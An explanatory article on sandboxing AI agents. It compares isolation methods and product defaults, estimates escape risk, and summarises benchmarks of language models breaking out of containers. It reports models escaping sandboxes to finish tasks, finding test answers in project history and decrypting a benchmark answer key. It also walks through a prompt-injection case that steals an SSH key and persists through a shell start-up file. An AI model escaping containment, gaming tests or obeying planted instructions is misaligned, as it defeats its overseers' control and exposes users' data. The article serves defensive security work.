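# Can a sandbox for AI agents be secure enough to be a routine safety measure?

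## What is a sandbox for an AI agent, and what is it meant to stop?

A sandbox is a restricted computing environment for a program that its user does not fully trust. It limits which files the program can open, which networks it can reach and which other programs it can start. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, read and write files, and use online services. A sandbox is meant to limit the damage when an agent makes a mistake or an outsider tricks it. Cloud companies have long run their customers' code in sandboxes, and in 2025 and 2026 the makers of AI agents built them into their own products.

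People disagree about how much risk remains and whether companies and private users can treat a sandbox as a routine precaution. Much depends on what the sandbox encloses, which in current products is often less than the word implies.

### How an agent acts on a computer

In July 2026 Scott Logic, a software consultancy, described a coding agent as a model, a runtime and a set of tools. The model only produces text. The runtime is an ordinary program, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which gives the model a list of tools. When the model's reply contains a request to use a tool, the runtime carries it out and returns the result. The model then produces its next reply.

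The model usually runs in a provider's data centre, so commands that run on a user's laptop come from a remote machine. Scott Logic concludes that a dishonest provider, or an intruder in its systems, could add tool requests to the model's real replies, and a runtime without safeguards would execute them.

These commands are dangerous because of the access they have. David Wiesen, an engineer at OpenAI, built the Windows sandbox for the company's coding agent, Codex. He explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* (2026) that Codex runs by default with a real user's permissions and can do "everything the user can do". On a developer's machine, that may include reading password files, deleting years of work and logging in to company servers. The computer's ordinary permissions help little because they mostly protect one user from another, and the agent runs as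 the user.

Until Wiesen's team built a sandbox for Codex on Windows, users could either approve nearly every command or let the agent run without restrictions. Constant approval is slow, and people soon stop reading what they approve. With a sandbox, the user sets the limits once and the agent works freely inside them.

### The sources of harm

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering report from May 2026, sorts the risks by where they start. The first source is the user, who may be malicious or careless. A user might tell the agent to bypass a check they find annoying, or to run a destructive command they do not understand.

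The model itself can also take a harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen its Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, search a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and recognise a benchmark and decrypt its answer key. Better models make fewer obvious errors, but Anthropic finds them better at discovering unexpected routes to a goal, including routes around restrictions that nobody wrote down.

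The remaining source is an outside attacker. Some attacks are conventional and target flaws in the runtime or the software around it. A newer kind is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. This works because the model receives both the user's request and the material as text. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats prompt injection as the primary threat to coding agents. The planted text can be in a downloaded project, a proposed code change, the project's history, the instruction files that agents read when they start, or a reply from a connected service.

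A sandbox can work against all of these without anyone having to identify which one is the cause. Anthropic argues that if a password never enters the sandbox, it can't be stolen from there, whether the cause is a user, an inventive model or an attacker. Training a model to behave well lowers the chance of a harmful action, while the sandbox limits the blast radius, the most damage an agent could do with the access it has.

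A local sandbox does little against a malicious user who controls the laptop, because that user can usually turn it off unless an employer manages the settings. On a provider's own servers, the sandbox mainly protects the company's infrastructure and isolates its customers from one another, as Anthropic describes for its claude.ai service.

The underlying problem is much older than language models. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to stop it from passing that data to the program's owner. Lampson noted that a leak generally leaves no sign, whereas wrong results give the customer evidence. The program could leak data through temporary files, its effect on the machine's speed, or the bill for the service. The owner has to receive the bill, and the program could encode information in it. Forbidding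 the program to call any other program would stop the leaks, but Lampson judged such total isolation "quite impractical". A customer who could accept some leakage might settle for limiting the amount.

Two years later, in 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out design principles that security engineers still use. One is least privilege, the rule that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (quoted in Shostack + Friends' *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege*, 2005). The rule mainly serves to limit the damage from an accident or error. An agent with its user's full access breaks it, but it is hard to say which privileges the agent should have instead. Wiesen found that AppContainer, a Windows sandbox for applications whose needs are known in advance, did not suit Codex, which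 may need a shell, a package manager, a build tool or whatever else the task requires.

### Kinds of isolation

The kernel is the central part of an operating system and controls memory, disks and network connections. Other programs use these through system calls, which are requests to the kernel. A flaw in the kernel can give a confined program control of the whole computer, so a sandbox's security depends heavily on how much of the host's kernel the agent's code can reach. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* places the available platforms on a spectrum according to how many functions they move out of the host's kernel and into a separate guest environment.

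The lightest sandboxes run the agent's commands directly on the user's system, and the kernel blocks some of their requests. macOS has a built-in mechanism for this called Seatbelt, and agents on Linux commonly use a tool called bubblewrap. The restrictions also apply to every program that a restricted command starts. NVIDIA considers this essential, because a runtime that only inspects commands beforehand cannot control what they do once they are running. But the agent still shares the host's kernel, its installed software and, depending on the settings, most of its files.

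A container is an isolated group of processes that has its own view of the system, including its files and list of running programs, but shares the host's kernel. Operators can limit access to the kernel by blocking system calls, but software breaks if they block too many. Agache, Brooker and colleagues report in *Firecracker* (2020) that a trivial Linux program needs 15 system calls, while a typical installation of Ubuntu Linux needs 224. Anyone running unknown software in a container therefore has to leave much of the kernel accessible to it.

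A container may not always be stronger than restrictions on a process. Scott Logic ranks containers higher, while NVIDIA groups Seatbelt, bubblewrap and ordinary containers together as systems that expose the host's kernel. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a sandbox for coding agents on macOS, ranks containers below small virtual machines but leaves Seatbelt's place open because it depends on the attack. In practice, the clearest difference may be that a container starts with little of the user's own material, so somebody has to add what the agent needs, while a restricted process starts with the user's whole system and somebody has to remove access.

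Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between the agent and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary program, in user space, and imitates Linux. For example, if a confined program requests its own process number, gVisor looks it up in its own table and the request never reaches the host. For some other requests, gVisor has to make system calls to the host itself, but only from a restricted set. gVisor's developers say that an attacker would need to exploit both their kernel and the host's, which share no code, to break out. Programs run somewhat slower under gVisor and cannot use any Linux feature it has not reproduced. NVIDIA prefers gVisor to a fully shared kernel but considers its guarantees different from those of a virtual machine, and potentially weaker.

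A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and software called a hypervisor separates it from the host. Code inside the VM can use every feature of that kernel, or even take it over, without reaching the host. The VM still shares the host's physical processor and memory, and its isolation depends on the hypervisor and its supporting software. These are much smaller than a general-purpose kernel and give an attacker fewer ways in, but they still have flaws. A VM also does not by itself prevent attacks that infer secrets from the behaviour of a shared processor.

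Creating a VM for every small job used to be too slow. Amazon built Firecracker to make this practical by leaving out most of what a full simulated computer contains. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million for QEMU, a widely used alternative. Agache and colleagues measured a start-up time of under 125 milliseconds and a memory overhead of less than 5 megabytes for each VM. That is fast and small enough to give an agent a fresh VM for each task. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system that does this, and the commercial agent platforms E2B and Vercel Sandbox also use Firecracker.

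Anthropic and OpenAI use almost the whole range. Besides Claude Code, Anthropic offers Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work.

| Product | Maker | Isolation for the agent's commands | Access to files on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, when it runs code | Anthropic | gVisor container on the company's servers | None |
| Claude Code with its sandbox on | Anthropic | Seatbelt or bubblewrap | Reads most files, writes in the project folder |
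| Claude Cowork | Anthropic | VM on the user's computer | A folder the user selects, plus a settings folder |
| Claude Code cloud session | Anthropic | VM on the company's servers | None |
| Codex on the user's computer | OpenAI | Seatbelt, bubblewrap or OpenAI's Windows sandbox | Reads most files, writes in the project folder |
| Codex cloud | OpenAI | Container on the company's servers | None |

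The choice of sandbox depends partly on who uses the agent and partly on what the agent must work with. Anthropic gave Cowork a VM because an office worker cannot be expected to judge a technical command, whereas most Claude Code users are developers. Wiesen called Windows Sandbox, a disposable VM, "a much stronger box", but rejected it because Codex had to work with the developer's actual files and tools.

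### Why files and networks both need limits

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a project from the internet. In one of the project's files, an attacker has planted an instruction to read the developer's private SSH key, which gives access to the company's servers, and send it to an outside address.

If the sandbox only prevents the agent from changing files outside the project, the attack succeeds because the agent can still read the key and send it out. A stricter rule could prevent it from reading the key, but if the network is open, the agent could still send out anything it is allowed to read, such as the project's source code and any passwords stored with it.

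Now suppose the sandbox blocks the network but leaves the files unprotected. The agent cannot send the key itself, but it can add a line to a start-up file that the terminal runs automatically. The next time the developer opens a terminal, that line runs outside the sandbox, with the developer's full access and an open network, and sends the key out. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) also uses the theft of SSH keys to argue for limiting both file and network access.

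By default, current sandboxes restrict writing more than reading. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read the entire computer except for certain blocked folders, and Scott Logic found that it also exposes environment variables, settings where developers often keep passwords. Codex can also read files almost anywhere. This access makes the agent's work more likely to succeed, but unless someone has blocked access to the key in the example, the agent can read it and only the network limit protects it.

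An egress control restricts where data may be sent from inside the sandbox. It is usually an allowlist, a list of approved addresses. Claude Code forces traffic from sandboxed commands through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against the list and asks the user about new ones. Codex gives its commands no network access by default. When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI allows the destinations it expects, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

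It matters where the rule is enforced. Wiesen's first Windows version changed settings that well-behaved programs check before connecting, so that their connections would fail. Any program that ignored the settings could still reach the network, and some harmless ones would have. The team therefore had Codex run its commands under a separate Windows account and used the system's firewall to block that account's outgoing traffic.

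Even a well-enforced allowlist can fail to stop data leaks. Claude Code's standard proxy checks the name of the destination but does not look inside encrypted traffic. Anthropic therefore warns that approving a broad address such as github.com, which hosts projects belonging to millions of people, can let data out.

### What a sandbox leaves open

Every practical sandbox has openings, because an agent that could reach nothing would be safe but useless. The most important opening is the project folder. The agent needs to change the files there, so it can also damage them or insert harmful code that somebody later runs. Codex makes a few subfolders read-only, including those that hold the project's version history and the agent's own settings. NVIDIA recommends this kind of protection because settings files can contain commands that run outside the sandbox.

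Software projects also depend on packages, ready-made components that developers download from public collections. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex cloud installs packages during a setup phase with network access. It then removes any stored passwords and starts the agent, which works offline unless the user has allowed network access. This suits projects whose packages are known at the start. An agent that discovers halfway through that it needs another package must have access to the package source, or a person to approve that access.

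The third opening is the connection to the model provider's service. Unless the model runs on the user's hardware, the user's requests and the files the agent reads must be sent to the provider. Anthropic states that this happens with or without a sandbox, so the sandbox does not keep that data private from the provider. Like the bill in Lampson's example, the connection is necessary for the service to work and could carry more information than its designers intended.

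### What runs outside

People often describe an agent as "in a sandbox" when only some of its actions take place there. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers the shell commands the agent runs and any programs those commands start. The agent's own tools for reading and editing files follow a separate permission system. Hooks (commands that run automatically at certain moments in a session) run directly on the user's computer, outside the sandbox. So do local connectors, the small programs that link an agent to a database or another application, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). When Claude controls the screen and opens applications, it does so on the user's real desktop.

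A user can close most of these gaps by running the entire runtime inside a container, a VM or a broader process sandbox. Anthropic advises this for anyone who lets Claude Code work without permission prompts, and does not consider the built-in command sandbox sufficient for fully unattended work. But a larger enclosure is less practical. The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside its VM, and whenever the VM failed to start, the product was unusable. Anthropic moved the agent's main program out of the VM and kept code execution inside, which it says had minimal effect on security. It also moved local connectors out, partly because some of them had to work with other programs on the computer. Administrators now have to decide which of those connectors to trust, as they would with any other software.

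Some tools also let commands run outside the sandbox by design. If a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude Code may ask the user for permission to run it again outside. If the sandbox cannot start, perhaps because a component is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. Administrators can change both settings. Codex applies its sandbox automatically in the default mode, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, but users can switch to full access.

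Remote connectors run on another company's servers. A local sandbox can stop the agent from contacting such a service, but it cannot control what the service does after accepting a request made with the user's account. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* therefore tells developers to set network rules according to where each connection runs.

All this makes it hard for a buyer to know what a product's sandbox covers. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, welcomed Anthropic's account of its systems in May 2026 because makers rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, and without that detail it is hard to judge how far to trust a sandbox.

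## What would make a sandbox secure enough to be routine?

A sandbox can be routine because its maker switches it on for everyone, or because people rely on it without judging each case. A weak sandbox may deserve to be on for everyone but not to be relied on in this way, just as drivers wear a seat belt on every trip but don't choose more dangerous roads because of it.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, has a modest sandbox. Its developers describe the sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary" but say it still limits access to files and programs "when the model does something dumb". To be worth switching on by default, such a sandbox only has to prevent more trouble than it causes through failed commands and extra settings for tools. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) revives the principle of psychological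 acceptability from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper. Under this principle, security should not make work much harder, since people avoid burdensome measures or turn them off. A sandbox can reduce that burden by replacing requests for permission. Anthropic found that its sandbox cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%.

The missing prompts also make the two meanings harder to separate. Claude Code runs sandboxed commands without user approval in one of its two sandbox modes. Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, also approves commands automatically once its agent sandbox is on. Anyone who uses either setting already relies on the sandbox for most commands, whether or not it is secure enough for that.

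### Which products switch it on

The makers of coding agents have not settled on a shared default for sandboxing. OpenAI's Codex sandboxes its commands unless the user overrides this default, which OpenAI does not let its own staff do. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, changed its recommended default in May 2026. Shell commands now run in a sandbox if they can work within its limits, and a small AI model reviews most of the others, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*. Zed, another code editor, turned on its sandbox for all users in version 1.14.

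Anthropic leaves Claude Code's sandbox off by default, and on Windows it works only inside the system's Linux environment. GitHub (2026) released sandboxes for its Copilot agent as a public preview in June. The one for the user's own computer is off by default, though companies can require their staff to use it. According to GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*, commands can still reach the open internet after the user turns it on. VS Code's sandbox is also a preview feature and off by default, according to Visual Studio Code's *AI settings reference*. OpenClaw and Kilo, another coding agent, leave theirs off too.

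| Product | Command sandbox by default | Network access once the sandbox is on, before the user changes anything |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | On | None |
| Cursor | On, for commands that can work within its limits | A list of common package and developer sites |
| Zed | On | None |
| Claude Code | Off | Asks about each new address |
| Copilot command-line agent | Off | Open internet, but no local network |
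| VS Code | Off | None in the full setting, open in a looser one |

You can't tell much about what a sandbox stops from the fact that it is on by default. Cursor's standard list of approved sites includes github.com, google.com and public file storage, and Anthropic warns that data can leave through broad addresses like these.

Users of cloud agents don't have to turn on a sandbox. GitHub starts a disposable Linux sandbox for each cloud session. Cursor runs its cloud agents on a dedicated machine, without approval prompts. Sandboxing is already routine in both senses for these agents, at least when their commands run on those machines.

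### What reliance requires

Even a sandbox that works leaves some danger, which security engineers call residual risk. If people rely on the sandbox without judging each case, somebody, usually an employer or the product's maker, has accepted that risk in advance. To accept it sensibly, they need to know which threat the sandbox should stop, roughly how often it fails, whether it is actually running, whether anyone would notice a failure, and how much harm a failure could do.

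A sandbox should be judged against a specific threat, because it can be strong against one danger and weak against another. A rule against writing outside the project folder will stop a confused agent from deleting the user's photographs. It does little against planted instructions to send data out, and an attacker with a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, may be able to remove the rule altogether. OpenClaw's developers refer to the model doing "something dumb", so they clearly have the confused agent in mind.

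Someone must also be able to check the configuration. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to run a few commands that should fail, such as creating a file in the user's home folder. Commands that users type into Claude Code themselves usually run outside the sandbox, so they don't test it. GitHub offers a command that lists the files and networks a sandboxed command could reach, and OpenAI lets users run any command under Codex's sandbox to see what happens.

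Checking a sandbox once is not enough, because a missing component or a downloaded project can later let commands run outside it. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, for example, a project's settings file could override a user's ban on rerunning failed commands outside the sandbox. Kilo's approach is better for people who want to stop checking, because it does not run a tool if it cannot enforce the sandbox, whereas Claude Code by default continues without one.

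Sandbox failures are hard to notice. Lampson's point that leaks leave no sign applies to agents too, and strong isolation can make failures even harder to detect. When companies evaluated Claude Cowork, their security teams found that the monitoring software on employees' computers could not monitor activity inside its VM. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

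The logs themselves need protection. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national security agencies, describes an invented case in which a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software updates. An insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them. The guidance recommends running agents where they cannot write to logs.

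The remaining condition is a limit on the damage a failure could do. Anthropic divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It believes that training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, but that the possible damage grows with every new ability and permission. In April 2026 it held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it judged the possible damage too great.

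The most useful limits still hold after an agent escapes the sandbox. GitHub's sandbox gives commands a placeholder instead of the user's real Git password, and a proxy inserts the real one only for approved destinations. But if the user lets a command run outside the sandbox, it may receive the real password. An access token that opens only one project keeps that limit wherever the command runs, and a spending cap enforced by a bank still applies. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar limit on data. In their design, a permanent agent keeps the user's profile and creates a temporary agent for each task, giving it only the information it needs. An attacker who takes over the temporary agent can leak only that information.

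Few everyday safeguards would meet all these conditions. People rely on door locks, for example, without knowing how often burglars defeat them. But meeting one condition can partly make up for missing another, and limiting the possible loss helps the most. Hardly anyone needs an exact failure rate when an agent works on a copy of a public project, in a throwaway VM with no passwords and no network, but the rate matters a great deal when the agent works on a laptop with access to a company's servers.

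### How many escapes are too many

Suppose testers run an agent in a sandbox 90 times and it never escapes. If the true escape rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no escapes is (1 − *p*)⁹⁰. When *p* is 3.3%, or one run in thirty, that chance is still about 5%, so at the usual 95% confidence level the test cannot rule out an escape rate of about 3.3%.

After *n* independent runs without an escape, the highest plausible escape rate is about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

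| Test runs without an escape | Highest plausible escape rate | Escapes in a million runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 3.3% | About 33,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower, but the clean runs alone cannot show that.

Even a very low escape rate may be too high for someone who runs agents many times. Suppose the rate is one escape per 100,000 runs. A company with a million runs a year should expect ten escapes a year, and has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of a year without any. A developer who runs an agent 20 times a day, 250 days a year, makes 5,000 runs a year and should expect one escape in 20 years. The developer might reasonably call the sandbox secure, but the company needs a team to deal with escapes.

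The expected yearly loss is the number of runs per year, times the escape rate per run, times the loss per escape. If a company has ten escapes a year and each costs $1,000 to clean up, it loses $10,000, which it may hardly notice. If each escape exposes a customer database and costs $5 million, the yearly loss is $50 million.

The average escape rate is a poor guide when a single escape could ruin a developer. A developer who expects one escape in 20 years still has a 5% chance of at least one in any given year. If one escape would end the business, only limiting the loss it could cause will help.

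All this assumes that test runs resemble real ones. Ninety repetitions of one task with one model reveal little about other tasks, and the count has to start again with a new model because it may find routes that the old one missed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that agents may behave differently during evaluation. They also say that the results of existing evaluation methods can change with small changes in wording and that these methods only partly capture real conditions, which can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. Benchmarks such as SandboxEscapeBench measure whether a model can break out of a container when it tries, not how often ordinary runs end in an escape.

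### Why an attacker spoils the estimate

A failure rate is a sensible way to measure the risk of accidents. If an agent misreads a request in one run out of 10,000 during realistic tests, it will probably do so about as often in use. But an attacker chooses what the agent reads, watches what happens and changes the next attempt. Zed's developers note that even when a flaw can be exploited only within a few hundred microseconds, attackers can keep trying and "they only need to succeed once".

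Anthropic's published figures for its model Claude Opus 4.7 on a test of prompt injection show that single attempts succeeded about 0.1% of the time, while attackers who could adapt over 100 attempts succeeded in 5% to 6% of cases. These figures measure the model's resistance, not the sandbox's, but they show how much a single-attempt rate can understate the danger. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) reports earlier research in which adaptive attacks succeeded 50% of the time against eight defences designed to stop prompt injection.

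Attacks on the sandbox itself may be even less regular. A flaw causes no escapes until someone finds it, but once an attacker can exploit it reliably, nearly every attempt may succeed, against every customer who runs the same version. The company in the example could go for years without an escape and then have thousands in a week, which nobody could have predicted from its average over the quiet years.

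Against attackers, it is more useful to estimate how much skill, time and money an escape would take, and to compare this with the value of what the agent can reach. If an escape takes a team of experts several months, a criminal probably won't attempt it to reach one hobbyist's project, but might to reach a bank, or if the same flaw works against a million customers at once.

### Why people trust browsers and cloud hosts

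Web browsers and cloud hosts run untrusted code every day. Almost every web page contains code that a stranger wrote, and the browser runs it in a sandbox without asking the user. Cloud companies run programs for anyone with a credit card, including criminals, on machines that also serve other customers. Nobody can give a reliable escape rate for either, and researchers and attackers have found ways out of both. People still use them without checking whether each web page or each customer sharing their server is trustworthy.

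This became acceptable because the makers assume that their sandboxes have flaws and keep looking for them. They test their software with many malformed inputs and invite outsiders to attack it, sometimes in public contests. Many pay bounties to researchers who report a flaw instead of selling it, usually more for serious flaws. The maker can then write a patch and send it to most users automatically, often within days. An escape that took an attacker months to develop may stop working soon after its first use.

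Browsers and cloud hosts also do fairly well on the other conditions. Both defend against a named threat, hostile code from strangers. Browser makers control the configuration on most users' machines, and many researchers look for signs of new attacks. Browsers limit the damage by separating sites, so a page from one site normally cannot read the user's mail on another.

Agent sandboxes benefit from some of this work. Anthropic reports that the long-established parts of its sandboxes, including gVisor and the hypervisors, have been dependable, but a proxy it wrote itself failed. It concludes that the weakest layer is usually the one a company built itself. Anthropic has published the code of Claude Code's sandbox so that outsiders can inspect it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, it received reports of several flaws in Claude Code through its disclosure programme. The newer parts may become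 as reliable as the old ones with time.

The comparison is limited because code on a web page does what its author wrote, and most authors are not trying to break out of the browser. An agent writes new commands whenever it meets an obstacle, and Anthropic has seen its models get around a sandbox to finish a task. Any ordinary run could therefore include a search for a way out, even without an attacker. Each new model is also better at this search, so a record of safe use with last year's model is weak evidence that the same sandbox will contain this year's.

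Browsers also treat what comes out of the sandbox as untrusted, and may warn the user before opening a downloaded program. But a coding agent is meant to produce programs that the user will run, often outside the sandbox.

The largest difference is that people often connect an agent to their mail, files and company systems, because it would be much less useful without them. A browser, by contrast, keeps a stranger's code away from the user's accounts, and a cloud host keeps its customers out of one another's accounts. Testing and patching the sandbox can't reduce what an agent can do with access that its user meant it to have.

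### What official guidance asks for

Governments have so far advised more caution than the product defaults reflect. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and the cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies recommend that governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, and never give them broad or unrestricted access. For repetitive work, they suggest considering whether a simpler solution would do, or whether the task is needed at all.

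In their guidance, the agencies recommend sandboxes as one measure among many, both for testing an agent before deployment and for restricting what a new agent can do at first. They say organisations should then extend the agent's access in stages and withdraw it if something goes wrong. They also ask for isolation that limits how far damage can spread, continuous monitoring, and a way to return the system to an earlier state. They want a person to approve any high-impact action, and the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions those are.

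This advice covers most of the conditions for relying on a sandbox, including modelling the threats, checking permissions, protecting the logs and limiting the loss. The exception is a dependable failure rate, which the agencies do not think current methods can provide. Their restriction to low-risk tasks makes sense because an organisation that cannot measure how often its sandbox fails can still choose tasks where a failure would do little harm.

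For threat modelling, the agencies refer readers to OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software security risks. Its list for agents, as summarised in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, mentions isolation in the fifth entry, about agents that run unsafe code "without proper isolation or review". The first four entries are malicious content that changes an agent's goals, misuse of legitimate tools, abuse of the agent's identity and privileges, and compromised components. A sandbox can reduce the damage from each of these, but an agent can misuse a legitimate tool or a valid password without escaping the sandbox.

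Some companies already give AI agents much more access than the agencies recommend. In May 2026, the month of the joint guidance, Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Its developers now routinely grant that access.

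## How well do the isolation layers hold against capable models?

An isolation layer can fail because it is badly configured, because it runs outdated software with a known flaw, or because it has a flaw nobody has found yet. Recent models get through badly configured containers quickly and cheaply. They take longer to get through layers that run outdated software, but the best models can now do it. There is much less evidence about undiscovered flaws, and it comes from a handful of tests run under very different conditions.

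### Containers with a planted weakness

The most detailed measurements come from SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), presented in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) put models into 18 different Linux containers and planted a known weakness in each. Every container ran inside a VM, so a model that got out of the container was still confined. A run counted as an escape if the model read a particular file outside the container.

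The researchers told the models that they were in a container and should break out, but didn't tell them which weakness to look for. In most scenarios the models had administrator rights inside the container. They could reach the internet but had no search tool. Each model got five runs per scenario. Each run initially had a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

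Eight of the scenarios had a misconfiguration that gave the container too much power, such as switching off most of its restrictions or sharing a sensitive folder with it. The other ten used outdated software with publicly known flaws, catalogued between 2016 and 2024. Security experts rated each scenario's difficulty from 1 to 5 by how long a specialist would need, which ranged from under ten minutes to one or two hours. All six scenarios at the two easiest levels were misconfigurations, and all five at the two hardest levels involved outdated software.

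| Model | Tokens allowed per run | Runs that ended in an escape |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | About 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | About 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | About 66% |
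| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | About 64% |

The last four figures are calculated from the failed runs that Marchand and colleagues report, assuming 90 runs per model. The paper is inconsistent about Opus 4.5, giving 49% in its main results and 56% in a later update.

The average escape rate of about half combines very different results across difficulty levels. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 escaped in nearly all runs at the two easiest levels, in 40% of runs at the middle level and in none at the two hardest. Many of these runs cost about a dollar. GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-5, perhaps partly because it stopped working before its budget ran out in 92% of its failed runs.

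Within two months of the paper's publication, Claude Mythos Preview had solved every scenario at least once in five tries. The rise from half to all of the scenarios reflects forty times the budget and a more generous measure as well as a better model. A model that escapes from a container in half of its runs will escape at least once in five tries 97% of the time. The share of all runs is a fairer comparison, and by that measure Mythos Preview still did far better than the other three models with the same budget. For an attacker who can keep trying, though, one success in five tries may be enough.

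Mythos Preview failed in 14 runs, and in all 14 the sandbox had stopped responding, usually because the model's own attack had crashed it. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and end the agent's work. That seems reasonable if someone is watching, but if a system restarts a crashed container and lets the agent continue, the crash only delays the agent.

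### What the escape rates mean

Marchand and colleagues warn that their rates are not the odds of a break-in at a defended company. They planted the weaknesses themselves, told the models to escape and had nobody monitoring the containers. The chance that an ordinary run ends in an escape is roughly a product of three chances:

P(escape) = P(usable weakness) × P(agent tries to get out) × P(success once it tries)

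In SandboxEscapeBench, every container has a usable weakness and the agent always tries to escape, so the benchmark measures only how often attempts succeed. As an invented example, suppose that in normal use one container in 20 has a usable weakness, the agent tries to escape in one run in 1,000, and half of those attempts succeed. One run in 40,000 then ends in an escape. If every attempt succeeds, the figure rises to one in 20,000. Once a model nearly always succeeds, a company can reduce the risk only by removing weaknesses or making attempts rarer. An attacker who uses prompt injection can make attempts much more common.

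The benchmark may also understate what models can do. The agents were simple, with no web search and no memory between runs, and Marchand and colleagues think better-designed agents might do better. Opus 4.5's success on the hard scenarios roughly doubled when it was told which weakness each one contained, so much of the difficulty lay in finding the weakness. An outsider who already knew the weakness might tell the model about it.

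Every scenario used a publicly known weakness, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model could escape from an up-to-date container with no known weakness. Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark* quotes the paper's judgment that correctly configured, up-to-date containers were still adequate for the models of the time. The updated paper is more cautious and recommends that developers treat plain isolation with Docker, the most common container software, as insufficient by default.

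### How hard it is to close the known gaps

In principle, misconfiguration is the easiest weakness to fix, because an administrator can remove it without waiting for a patch. But many agents run in developers' tools, improvised test systems and quickly built prototypes, where AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* says such mistakes easily arise.

The benchmark's history suggests that careful people make these mistakes too. While building it, Marchand and colleagues found that models had escaped in four unplanned ways. Two relied on default login details that the team had left on the surrounding VM, and two on additional flaws in the old kernels chosen for the scenarios. The team closed each gap. They were specialists building a system meant to have one known way out, and they were reading records of what the models did. A company that sets up a container for everyday work has less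 reason to look for unplanned escapes.

Unlike SandboxEscapeBench, a test published in December 2026 included containers with no planted weakness. It is described in *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026), a sponsored article in Help Net Security by Arnaud Fanthomme, a researcher at the security company Escape. Fanthomme's team put four Claude models into eleven containers and asked them to read a file on the host. Nine containers had a misconfiguration. The other two shared the same careful settings, but one was an ordinary container and the other ran under gVisor.

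Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5 escaped from the first eight misconfigured containers, and Opus 5.5 also escaped from the ninth. Haiku, the smallest model, escaped from the five easiest, and each escape took less than four minutes and cost less than 30 cents. No model escaped from either of the carefully configured containers.

This is encouraging, but the test was small. The team made 63 runs, only some of them against the two containers that held. By the rule of three, even 63 clean runs would leave an escape rate of nearly 5% possible. The budget was two dollars per attempt, and when a stronger model could not escape a container, it stopped after trying between seven and 22 things. An ordinary agent that meets an obstacle during a task might try about that hard, so the result is relevant to accidents. A determined attacker would spend far more, and larger budgets led to more escapes in SandboxEscapeBench.

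Careful settings can also protect against flaws nobody knows about yet. Fanthomme describes a Linux kernel flaw that went unnoticed for about nine years, until the Chinese company Tencent found it with help from an AI system. On four of the five Linux versions Tencent tested, ordinary users could reach the faulty code only because the system left a device open to everyone. An administrator who had closed that device as a general precaution would have blocked the attack without knowing the flaw existed.

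### Stronger isolation under attack

If a container fails because it shares the host's kernel, a separate kernel should help. Edera sells a product that gives each container its own kernel by running it in a small VM. Edera evaluated its product against the 18 scenarios from SandboxEscapeBench and reported that it blocked 16 and mitigated one. It ran 14 of the scenarios on a live system and assessed the other four without running them, because they need software that the product does not contain.

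In the remaining scenario, an operator had shared the host's files with the zone, and Edera was able to read and change them from inside. The company blames the configuration, which is fair, but a VM doesn't protect files that somebody has deliberately shared with it.

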